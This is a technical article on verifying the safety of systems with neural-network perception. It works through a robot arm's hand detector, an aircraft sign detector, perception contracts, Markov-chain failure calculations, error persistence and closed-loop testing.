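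The faster camera may help less than it appears to. Five misses in a row at 20 frames a second last 0.25 seconds, and two in a row at 10 frames a second last 0.2, so if the detector misses a glove for as long as the glove is in view, the extra frames gain very little. It may be better to write the limit in seconds rather than frames, so that nobody can meet it on paper by buying a faster camera.

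Enlarging the stop zone also lets the system tolerate more misses, with each extra miss requiring another 0.21 metres. But a larger zone contains the operator's hands more often, so the arm stands still for longer. Beyond some size, these stops use up the time the company hoped to save by not using a laser scanner.

The limit applies only if the hand crosses the edge of the zone in view of the camera. If a hand comes out from behind a box 0.9 metres from the arm, no margin is left, and the arm might not stop in time even if the detector finds the hand at once. The limit also does not cover a hand that is already inside the zone when a stopped arm restarts. For that case, the controller waits for ten "no hand" outputs in a row before restarting, which is enough as long as the detector does not miss the hand ten times in a row.

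### An aircraft alert with a numerical target

The sorting arm's limit specifies which sequences of errors are dangerous but not how often they may occur. Pai derives an allowable rate for a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and ordinary software decides from several images whether to confirm it. The derivation starts with the aircraft and works down to the network.

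A malfunction of the alert counts as minor, because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the system only helps if they are distracted. Aviation guidance allows minor failures with a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system had divided up the permitted failures and allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Because a flight passes two such signs on average, Pai works with half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴. (He states it as a limit per flight, though the halving suggests that it applies to each sign.)

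The confirmation software has 12 images to work with. This number comes from the earlier assessment, and can be roughly reconstructed from its inputs. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the aircraft can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Reacting takes up 46 metres and braking 20, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for finding the sign, enough for 12 images at about ten a second. The 19 metres are the same kind of margin as the 0.435 metres in the sorting cell.

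The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. So it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses in different images were independent, which Pai concedes they are not, the probability of failing to confirm the sign would be

$$\Pr(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

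Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. The sum reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image in ten, so its recall in testing must be at least 0.9.

The allowed miss rate depends on the chosen threshold of six detections. It would fall to about 9% of images if the software required seven detections and rise to about 18% if it required five. A lower threshold presumably also lets more false alarms through. Pai does not yet account for false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The allowed miss rate also depends on the probability formula. The earlier assessment used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of up to 19% with a threshold of five. By Pai's formula, that miss rate gives a failure probability of about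 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for the share of misses among the 12 images. It is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12:

$$\frac{12 \times 0.1 + \sqrt{12 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}}{12} \approx 0.187$$

This amounts to 2.2 misses, so three misses in one window exceed it. But under the same formula, a network that misses exactly 10% of images would have three or more misses in about 11% of windows, and the software would still confirm nearly all of those signs. If the ratio were a strict limit on every window, a network that meets the other requirements would fail, so the ratio makes more sense as a warning level.

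The last step is to calculate how much test data is needed. Pai wants a probability of at least 99.9% that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) of the true rate. According to a general inequality, this requires 26,393 independent test images that represent the conditions of use. Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data.

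A recall of 90% is enough here because the pilots remain the main protection and the software can combine 12 images. In the sorting cell, nothing else stops the arm and the detector has only three frames, so the engineer can't reuse Pai's figure of 0.1. The engineer can still use the same method, which is to set a target for the whole system, work out how many outputs the system has time to use, and solve for the error rate.

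### Perception contracts

The limit of two misses rests on a sum that someone did by hand for one simple controller. A perception contract is a more general way to write such a limit. It bounds the perception component's output for each true state of the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* defines it through two conditions. Let *x* be the true state, *e* the surroundings (lighting or weather, for example) and *h*(*x*, *e*) the component's output. Let *M*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the contract permits in state *x*, and let *I* be a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The conditions are:

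$$\text{Conformance: } h(x,e) \in M(x) \text{ for every } x \in I \text{ and every } e \text{ in the operating conditions}$$

$$\text{Correctness: } f(x, g(y)) \in I \text{ for every } x \in I \text{ and every } y \in M(x)$$

Here *g* is the controller, which turns an output *y* into a command, and *f* gives the state that follows. Conformance means the component's outputs stay inside the bound. Correctness means any output inside the bound, even an inaccurate one, keeps the system safe. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe.

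For the sorting cell, the contract would look like this:

| True state | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|
| No hand in the stop zone | Either |
| A hand has entered, the arm is moving, fewer than two misses so far | Either |
| A hand has entered, the arm is moving, two misses so far | "Hand" only |
| A hand is in the zone, the arm is at rest, fewer than nine "no hand" outputs in a row | Either |
| A hand is in the zone, the arm is at rest, nine "no hand" outputs in a row | "Hand" only |

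The sum of distances establishes correctness if the hand moves no faster than 1.6 metres a second. The contract limits only misses, so the company needs a separate limit on false alarms. It can derive that limit from how much it expects the cell to produce.

Engineers can prove correctness, because it concerns the controller and the physics, but they can check conformance only on data, because it concerns the learned component. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), which develops an earlier form of the idea, acknowledges that any claim about how closely the bound matches the perception system needs empirical evaluation, since nobody fully understands how that system depends on its surroundings. It also suggests using the method to find the range of conditions in which the system is safe, which would help to define the operating conditions.

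*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies landing aircraft by camera, does not require every output to conform. The user chooses the share of outputs that should conform, how far the measured share may lie from the true one, and the confidence required. The inequality that Pai uses then gives the number of samples needed. This quantifies the uncertainty but does not remove it. If a detector satisfied the sorting cell's contract for 99.9% of the hands that enter the zone, an operator who reaches in 200 times an hour would still encounter a violation about every five hours. The guarantee also covers only conditions like those in the samples, so testing a contract on bare hands does not show whether it holds for gloved ones.

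### Correcting outputs while the system runs

A contract starts from the true state, which the running system doesn't know. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore use an inverse contract, which takes the component's output and gives a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. They learned such a contract for the camera system of a small quadcopter. A controller that took account of the whole set landed the quadcopter safely on a pad, while a controller that didn't use the contract failed to.

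*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adds the rule that the controller acts as though the most dangerous state in the set were the true one. If the set contains distances of 12 to 20 metres to the car ahead, for example, the controller brakes as though the car were 12 metres away. A proof shows that the corrected system stays safe, provided that the set always contains the true state and that a command which is safe in one state is also safe in any less dangerous state.

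The article tests this on a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers make 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. When neural networks handled perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of these. The corrected car took only 2.8% longer on average than one with perfect perception, so its safety did not come from driving very slowly.

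The proof requires the set to contain the true state every time. In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state lay outside the set at some point, so the proof did not apply. In separate test data, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of observations.

In the detailed results, nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller and none with another, a difference the article does not discuss. All three controllers used the same networks on the same roads and in the same weather. A likely reason for the difference is that each controller steers the car into somewhat different positions, and the learned sets are wrong in some positions and right in others. If so, conformance depends on the controller as well as the perception component. A company that changes the sorting arm's path would then have to check conformance again, even if it leaves the detector unchanged.

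The condition about dangerous states also limits where the method applies. It seems reasonable for the sorting arm, because a stop that is safe when a hand is close is also safe when the hand is farther away. It may fail for the dressing robot if the robot cannot tell whether the user is leaning on it. An emergency stop may be right in one case and harmful in the other, so neither state can be treated as the more dangerous one.

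### Generating the assumption automatically

The engineer of the sorting cell could find the right bound with one sum, but one sum is not enough for a system with more states and a more complicated controller. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how software can derive the bound. The method analyses the system without its neural network, then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that guarantees the safety requirement. The weakest assumption permits the output sequences of every network that would keep the system safe and excludes only the others. The paper demonstrates the method on an autonomous aircraft that uses a complex network for perception.

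The sorting cell shows why the weakest assumption is useful. In the first three frames after a hand enters, the detector can produce eight different sequences of "hand" and "no hand". The arm stops in time if the sequence contains at least one "hand", as seven of them do. The weakest assumption therefore excludes only the sequence with three misses. Requiring the detector to find the hand in the first frame would exclude four sequences, three of them harmless, and might rule out a usable detector.

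The assumption describes sequences of outputs, so it captures consecutive misses, which a limit on recall cannot. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest deriving training and testing requirements from the assumption. A test team could then collect short recordings of hands entering the zone and count how often the detector misses the hand in all of the first three frames, instead of scoring thousands of unrelated images.

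They also suggest using the assumption as a monitor while the system runs. In the sorting cell, the assumption is about the hand as well as the detector's outputs, so this monitor would also need an independent sensor, such as the light barrier. If there is room for the barrier far enough from the arm, the company may as well let it stop the arm directly.

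## Calculating system failure from measured component errors

The contract for the sorting cell requires the detector to spot a hand in at least one of the first three frames after the hand enters the stop zone, because otherwise the arm may stop too late. A real detector will sometimes fail to do this, so an engineer has to use the errors measured on test data to calculate the probability that the whole system violates a requirement.

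Test results for a classifier usually come as a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports each possible class for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate the system's failure probability from such a table.

### From the matrix to a Markov chain

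The method builds a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves from state to state and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. It treats the perception component as a black box and needs only the matrix and the controller's rules. The steps are:

1. Fix the true state of the environment, for example that a pedestrian is standing on the pavement.
2. Pick a state of the machine, such as a car's position and speed.
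3. For each report that the perception component could make, read its probability from the matrix, in the column for the true state.
4. Let the controller act as though the report were true, and note which state follows.
5. Add the report's probability to the transition from the current state to that next state.
6. Repeat this for every report and every state of the machine.

Step 5 adds probabilities because different reports can lead to the same action. As a formula, the probability of moving from state *s*<sub>1</sub> to state *s*<sub>2</sub> is

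$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} C(y, x)$$

Here *x* is the true state of the environment, and *C*(*y*, *x*) is the share of test items of class *x* that the component reported as *y*. *O*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) is the set of reports that make the controller take the system from *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>2</sub>.

A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies a requirement written in temporal logic. In effect, it finds every path that satisfies the requirement, multiplies the transition probabilities along each path, and adds up the results. The multiplication assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next.

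The result holds for one true state. An engineer who knows how often each true state occurs can combine the results for all the states, weighting each by its state's frequency.

### A car and a pedestrian

Badithela and colleagues apply the method to a car on a road of 65 cells. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. Its speed is the number of cells it covers per step, and can change by at most one per step. The controller follows a plan for stopping at cell 56 when the report is "pedestrian", slows the car to a speed of 1 when the report is "object", and accelerates it to the maximum speed when the report is "empty".

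The illustrative matrix describes a poor detector:

| Report | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

When a pedestrian is present, the car is generally less likely to stop correctly if it starts faster or has a higher maximum speed. A fast car needs many steps to brake and covers more ground in each, so it has fewer chances to recover from a wrong report. Maximum speed matters less for a car that starts slowly, because it would need several "empty" reports in a row to become fast.

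The case with an initial and maximum speed of 10 can be worked out by hand. If the car slows by one at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which takes it from cell 1 to cell 56 with nothing to spare. In each of the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, since both make the car brake, and together they have a probability of 12/15. In the last step only "pedestrian" brings the car to rest. The chance of a correct stop is therefore

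$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895$$

The paper prints 0.895 instead of 0.0895 because of a misplaced decimal point. A value of 0.895 would contradict the paper's finding that the car is most likely to stop when its maximum speed is 1. At that speed only the last report matters, so the chance of stopping is 10/15, or about 0.67. With the same detector, the car stops for the pedestrian about two times in three at the low speed and about one time in eleven at the high speed.

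Developers of safety-critical detectors usually aim for high recall, in this case for pedestrians. Precision is the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct. Raising one typically lowers the other, and Badithela and colleagues give a rule for building a matrix from any pair of values. For a car with a maximum speed of 1, two such pairs give these results:

| Detector | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on when there is none |
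|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.9, precision 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall 0.6, precision 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The paper reports the same pattern at a maximum speed of 5. The detector with high recall does better on the requirement to stop and worse on the requirement not to stop without a reason, so maximising either measure makes the system worse at meeting one of the requirements. Someone still has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one failure to stop for a pedestrian, but the calculation gives them the two probabilities they need.

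### Three misses at the sorting arm

For the sorting arm, the true state is that a hand has just entered the stop zone while the arm is moving. Suppose the detector misses the hand in 5% of frames that show one. The chain is then short:

| Current state | After "hand" (0.95) | After "no hand" (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| No misses yet | Arm stops in time | One miss |
| One miss | Arm stops in time | Two misses |
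| Two misses | Arm stops in time | Limit broken |

The limit is broken only if three misses occur, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. If the operator's hand enters the zone 200 times a shift, the limit will be broken on average 0.025 times a shift, or once every 40 shifts.

Now suppose that misses tend to persist, so that after one miss the detector misses the next frame with probability 0.6. The probability of three consecutive misses becomes 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, which is 144 times as high. The expected rate of events in the cell rises from one in 40 shifts to 3.6 per shift. Not all of these would injure the operator, because the limit allows for a hand moving quickly towards the arm.

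Both detectors can have the same confusion matrix. The second also misses 5% of frames overall if about 2.1% of the frames in which it finds the hand are followed by a miss. A test on shuffled images would not reveal any difference between the detectors.

Even more extreme cases are consistent with the matrix. If one entry in 20 is by a gloved hand that the detector never finds, and the detector finds every other hand immediately, it still misses 5% of frames, but the limit is broken ten times a shift. Isolated misses never break the limit, so a 5% miss rate is compatible with anything from zero to ten events a shift.

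Persistence also changes which improvements are worth making. With independent frames, halving the miss rate makes three misses in a row eight times rarer. If misses persist with probability 0.6, halving the miss rate only halves the number of these events, to 1.8 a shift, while halving the persistence to 0.3 reduces it to 0.9.

Persistence matters even more for the restart rule, which fails if the detector misses a resting hand ten times in a row. At a 5% miss rate with a hand resting there the whole time, this would happen about once in 34,000 years if frames were independent, but about once every eight minutes with a persistence of 0.6.

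### Why errors come in runs

The detector's errors on successive frames of a slow or resting hand can't be treated as independent, because the frames are nearly identical and a fixed network repeats its error on the same image.

The assumption is still common. Software that tracks objects through video typically uses a standard model in which each object has some probability of being detected at each time step, regardless of whether it was detected earlier. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated, and adds lasting detection failures to the model. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) fitted the standard model to video data and also found that it misrepresents the probability of detection.

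How strongly errors depend on one another varies with their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated cars, considers a sensor that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. It treats errors caused by rain as independent, but not errors caused by a poorly reflecting car surface, because the surface stays the same from one measurement to the next. (A raindrop that stays on a camera lens would also cause dependent errors.) The article therefore uses a separate formula for each cause to calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence from single-frame errors.

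The limit derived for the aircraft sign detector depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Pai allowed the network to miss the sign in 10% of images because, with independent misses, the software would fail to confirm only about 5 in 100,000 signs. If the network instead missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, its recall would still be 90%, but the software would fail to confirm one sign in ten, 2,000 times as many. The actual failure rate presumably lies between these extremes, and nobody can tell where from the recall alone.

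Simulations of driving support the view that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the number of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used an error model with memory to simulate a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection increased the share of runs without a collision, but only until the detection frequency reached about 75%. The length of the intervals without detection had a much greater effect. The 75% threshold is specific to that simulated car and its controller, so it does not show how good a hand detector must be.

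A simulation closer to the sorting cell gives a more ambiguous result. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, injected faults into the joint sensors of a simulated robot arm that drilled or welded near a person's hands. They counted each recorded sample with the tool within 0.2 metres of a hand as a safety violation. In 50 trials per task, a constant offset in a sensor's readings led to 1,402 violations in welding and 1,092 in drilling, while random noise led to none. The noise led to no violations because the path planner usually could not plan until it stopped, so the arm was late or skipped a step. With a constant offset, the planner received consistent wrong values and used them to plan movements. A different planner might have handled the noise less safely.

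### Adding memory or splitting the matrix

One remedy is to make the chain's miss rate depend on the previous frame. In the sorting cell, the engineer would measure one miss rate for frames that follow a miss and another for frames that follow a detection. The chain's states already count misses, so it needs no extra states. However, the engineer now needs recordings of consecutive frames, each correctly labelled. If 60% of misses are followed by another miss, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 misses. At an overall miss rate of 5%, collecting them takes about 7,400 frames with hands in them, and more in practice, because misses in the same run share a cause and so provide less information.

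Finding out whether there is a problem takes much less work. If the probability of three misses in a row is 0.018 per entry, a recording of one shift with 200 entries has about a 97% chance of containing at least one such run. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance would be 2.5%. A company should probably make this recording before working on a more detailed model.

A memory of one frame may still be too short. After ten missed frames in a row, the cause is more likely to be a glove than a passing blur, so the probability of another miss is above 0.6. The model would underestimate how often long runs of misses occur, and those are the ones that matter for the restart rule.

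The other remedy is to measure a separate matrix for each condition that lasts. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 time steps each, starting with a probability of at least 0.9 on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

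| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix from all images | 0.307 |

The single matrix overstates the danger roughly tenfold by day and understates it considerably in the dark. Using it assumes that the light changes at random at every time step, in the proportions of bright and dark images in the dataset. No airport has such lighting, so the figure of 0.307 describes no real situation.

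An engineer may not know in advance which conditions will occur or in what order. For this case, Watson and colleagues provide a rule. Suppose that every kind of stretch has a failure probability of at most ε, provided the system starts it in an acceptable condition, and that it also leaves the system in such a condition if it has not failed. Then the probability of failure over *k* stretches in any order is at most

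$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

With ε = 0.01, for example, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 0.096. This bound is generally higher than the true value, but the engineer can calculate it without predicting the weather.

Splitting the matrix accounts for darkness lasting over time, but the calculation still treats errors within a dark period as independent given the aircraft's state, so it will not show whether the network repeatedly misreads a particular patch of tarmac.

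The calculation also needs a dataset for every combination of condition and system state. Suppose the sorting cell distinguishes three kinds of lighting, bare and gloved hands, and four ranges of distance from the gripper. That makes 24 miss rates to estimate. Estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent images, so the total is about 44,000. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the company has to collect images from thousands of separate hand entries. A sensible team would split the data only by conditions that the cell will encounter and that noticeably change the detector's performance, starting with gloves.

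### Weighting errors by their effect on the task

Another reason to use a separate matrix for each range of distances is that errors at different distances have different consequences. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) extends the Markov-chain method to do this. It groups objects into 10-metre bands by their distance from the car, with one matrix per band, and the chain uses the matrix for the band that applies at each step.

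The paper's second kind of matrix has classes such as "at least one pedestrian" and "at least one pedestrian and one obstacle", chosen according to what makes the planner act differently. A car that has to stop for a group of pedestrians needs to know that someone is there, not how many people there are, so a frame in which the detector finds one pedestrian out of three counts as correct.

The test ran YOLOv3, an older object detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset it had not been trained on. Within 10 metres it found 31 of 152 pedestrians. The calculated probability that the car met its requirements was only about 20% at a maximum speed of 1. This is close to the detector's recall at short range, as expected when a slow car's stop depends on the last report. Splitting the detector's results by distance doubled the calculated probability at low speeds, and counting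 them by what the planner needs raised it further.

Both changes exclude errors that would not have affected the car, so the estimate should be closer to the truth. They do not improve the detector or make the car safer. But the paper leaves runs of errors to later work, and these could move the estimate in the other direction.

Several other proposals use one or a few scores instead of calculating a probability of failure. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) sorts objects into three ranks of collision risk and measures recall for each. A detector that finds two of four vehicles in an image has an ordinary recall of 50% whether it found the nearest two or the farthest two, but measuring recall by rank shows the difference. The equivalent for the sorting cell would be to report recall separately for hands near the gripper.

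A more elaborate approach scores errors by their effect on the planned path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) trains a planner to predict where a car will drive, given the objects around it. The more an error changes the prediction, the worse it scores, so nobody has to decide in advance that close objects matter more. To test how the score responds to missed objects, the researchers removed each detection with a fixed probability, so these errors were again independent of one another.

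Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied this score to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. It correlated only somewhat with mean average precision, the standard measure, which ignores an object's distance. It also responded differently to dense traffic, high speed, bends and intersections. The choice of score can therefore change which detector looks best, but finding out which score is right requires measuring how well the car drives. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares standard, distance-weighted and planner-based scores with actual driving performance, which it treats as the most reliable measure of the whole system.

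Scores of this kind are useful for choosing between two hand detectors. They cannot replace the calculation for the sorting arm, because they have no units that would let an engineer compare them with a permitted number of events per shift.

### Building a controller around the errors

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses the measured errors to design the controller, whereas the calculations so far have only evaluated a fixed one. In the main example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9.

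In the first stage, the method runs one or more quick checks on every test input to see whether the network's report deserves trust. One check asks whether the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. Another asks whether the report would stay the same under any small change to the input. Each combination of results gets its own confusion matrix. With the confidence check alone, 49,000 test inputs gave these counts:

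| True situation | Passed, "collision" | Passed, "clear" | Failed, "collision" | Failed, "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on a collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

By these counts, a robot that continues after every "clear" report would overlook 533 of the 5,621 collision courses (9.5%). If it continues only when the report also passes the check, it would overlook 180 (3.2%). But the check would make it wait in 8,571 of the 43,379 harmless cases (about 20%), in addition to the 22% in which a false alarm already makes it wait.

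(Anyone who reproduces the paper's figures should note that its formula divides each count by all the inputs in the same row. Its worked example divides by those with the same check result, and it prints 242 in one place instead of 180.)

In the second stage, an engineer writes a Markov model of the robot as though its perception were perfect. A program then adds the network's errors, so that the controller decides using the report and the check results, not the true situation. The third stage searches for good controllers by varying the probability that the controller waits, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for each combination of report and check result. With one check there are four such probabilities and 14,641 possible controllers. A model checker evaluates each controller. The method discards those that lead to collisions too often and keeps those for which no other controller is both safer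 and faster.

The controllers came closer to what perfect perception would allow when the method used one check, and slightly closer with two. For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. These typically performed differently than predicted once the network's errors were included. In a second application, which alerts inattentive drivers of automated cars, no controller designed this way was predicted to meet the requirements, while DeepDECS found some that did.

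The paper also proves that if no controller meets the requirements with perfect perception, none will with a network, so it makes sense to try the model with perfect perception first. If the sorting arm could not stop in time even with a flawless detector, the company would need different brakes or a larger zone rather than a better detector.

Some features of the robot example do not carry over to an arm beside a person. The example assumes that collisions are not catastrophic and allows them on up to one journey in ten. A collision takes 2.57 units of time and a wait takes 5, so aiming for a short journey favours occasional collisions. The model also resamples the situation and the network's report after each wait, whereas a real robot waiting in front of something its network misjudges would probably get the same wrong report again.

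Running time also limits which checks can be used. The confidence check took about 0.2 milliseconds, but both checks together took up to 110 milliseconds on a laptop. In the sorting cell, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds reduces the number of tolerable misses from two to one, so only the confidence check is practical there. That check does not catch errors that the network makes with high confidence, such as a score near zero for an unfamiliar glove.

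The guarantees also depend on test data that represent the conditions of use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer that later has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes handling such changes by updating the network, remeasuring its uncertainty and generating a new controller while the robot operates. But remeasuring the errors requires correct labels for the new conditions, and in the sorting cell someone would have to supply these before the new controller could be trusted near a hand.

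## Testing the whole system and correcting the specification

The calculations so far used errors measured on stored images. But in the working cell, the detector's output moves the arm, and the arm's position affects what the camera sees next. If the detector misses a hand, the arm keeps moving, and the gripper may then cover part of the hand and make it even harder to find. Tests on stored recordings can't capture this effect, because the recorded arm follows the same path whatever the detector reports. Engineers call such tests offline, or open-loop. In an online, or closed-loop, test, the component's outputs control a real or simulated system.

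### Small errors that add up

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of the two kinds of test in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, that steer a car from camera images, using 50 randomly generated scenarios in a driving simulator. In the offline test, each network estimated the steering angle for images from a car that the simulator steered correctly, and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the car itself, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

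| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The tests disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In one of these scenarios, the network's error was below one degree in every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Each small error moved the car slightly, the next image came from the new position, and the errors added up. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the general reason, which is that an offline test scores a driving system in situations an expert driver got into, while an online test scores it in situations its own driving led to.

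No scenario passed online after failing offline, which suggests that offline tests may be too lenient but are never too strict. The group's follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), supports this, as large offline errors always led to severe safety violations online. But in the first study, only four scenarios passed online for one network and nine for the other, so there was little chance of finding an exception. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) had already reported that a model with a relatively high prediction error may drive well.

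A later experiment with a real car found that errors on recorded data did not always predict failures on the road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered camera images and laser-scanner data in 72 ways, for example by adding snow, blur or noise. They measured the effect of each change on recorded data, then applied the changes that ran fast enough for real-time use while a Volkswagen drove itself along a street at 20 kilometres an hour. Raindrops drawn onto the images caused a fairly large steering error on the recordings, but the car completed its route even at the strongest setting. A filter that keeps only fine detail caused an eighth of that error (measured as the average squared error), but at the strongest setting the run ended in a collision after 96% of the route.

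The laser scanner gave similar results. The car failed at all three strengths of one kind of noise, even though more than 96% of the detections remained intact on average. Thinning out the data removed up to about a third of the detections, but the car still completed its route. During the drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly vanish from the detections and reappear, so the timing of the misses may matter more than their number, as it does for the sorting arm. With only about one drive per setting, chance may explain some individual results.

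Offline scores can still be informative if they measure the right thing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for driving systems tested both offline and in closed-loop simulation. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path showed no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. Across eight systems, an offline score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The most cautious system ranked third offline but fifth in the simulator, where slow driving lowers the score. Eight systems is a small sample, and a ranking does not show how often even the best system fails.

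In the sorting cell, the hand detector's output affects its next input less than a steering network's output does in a car. The camera is fixed and the arm only moves or stops, so errors don't accumulate as steering errors do. An offline test on consecutive frames is therefore probably more informative for the detector than for a steering network. The test still omits every scene in which the arm is in a position it never reached during the recording.

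### Searching a simulated workplace

Adigun and colleagues test the detector in a simulation of the whole cell, including the arm, belt, objects, camera and operator. They describe each scene by its domain features, which are measurable properties of the environment that affect the learned component. Examples are the illuminance (how much light falls on the workspace), the positions of the operator and camera, and the contrast between operator and background. Searching a handful of these values is much easier than searching all the pixel values in an image. Each combination also produces a scene that could exist, which random changes to pixels usually do not.

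Domain features are an extension of RiskML, a notation for modelling risks. The group had outlined its approach shortly before in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and Giusti, 2021), which linked goals, risk events and indicators for a similar robot arm. In a RiskML model of the cell, a situation in which the operator's hands are close to the arm can lead to the event "insufficient distance", which threatens the goal of avoiding contact. The event occurs exactly when the operator is closer to the arm than the protective separation distance, and software can check this condition in every simulated run.

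The software runs a simulation, measures the distance between person and robot, and uses the result to choose settings that may bring them closer together. In one run, where the camera saw only part of the operator's left hand, the software found a violation after the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second. The objects and the arm moved faster, so the required distance grew. The arm was also no longer synchronised with the objects, and the last object fell off the end of the belt.

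A test on single images would probably not reveal this failure, because belt speed hardly changes how one image looks. The same applies to the sorting cell, where a faster arm could make the detector inadequate even if the detector made no more errors than before. If the arm moved at 1.0 metre a second instead of 0.5 and still halted within 0.3 seconds, the distance it needs would rise from 0.965 to 1.09 metres. The spare margin would shrink to 0.31 metres and each missed frame would use up 0.26 metres, so the system could no longer tolerate two misses in a row, only one.

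After many runs, the software labels each run by whether the robot kept the required distance. It then fits a decision tree, which splits the runs by one feature at a time. Each path through the tree gives a readable rule. In the example from Adigun and colleagues, illuminance below 100 lux made violations very likely, and engineers can respond by lighting the workspace better. Above 100 lux, certain combinations of features also made violations more likely. For these cases, Adigun and colleagues suggest retraining the network on counterexamples built from the rule.

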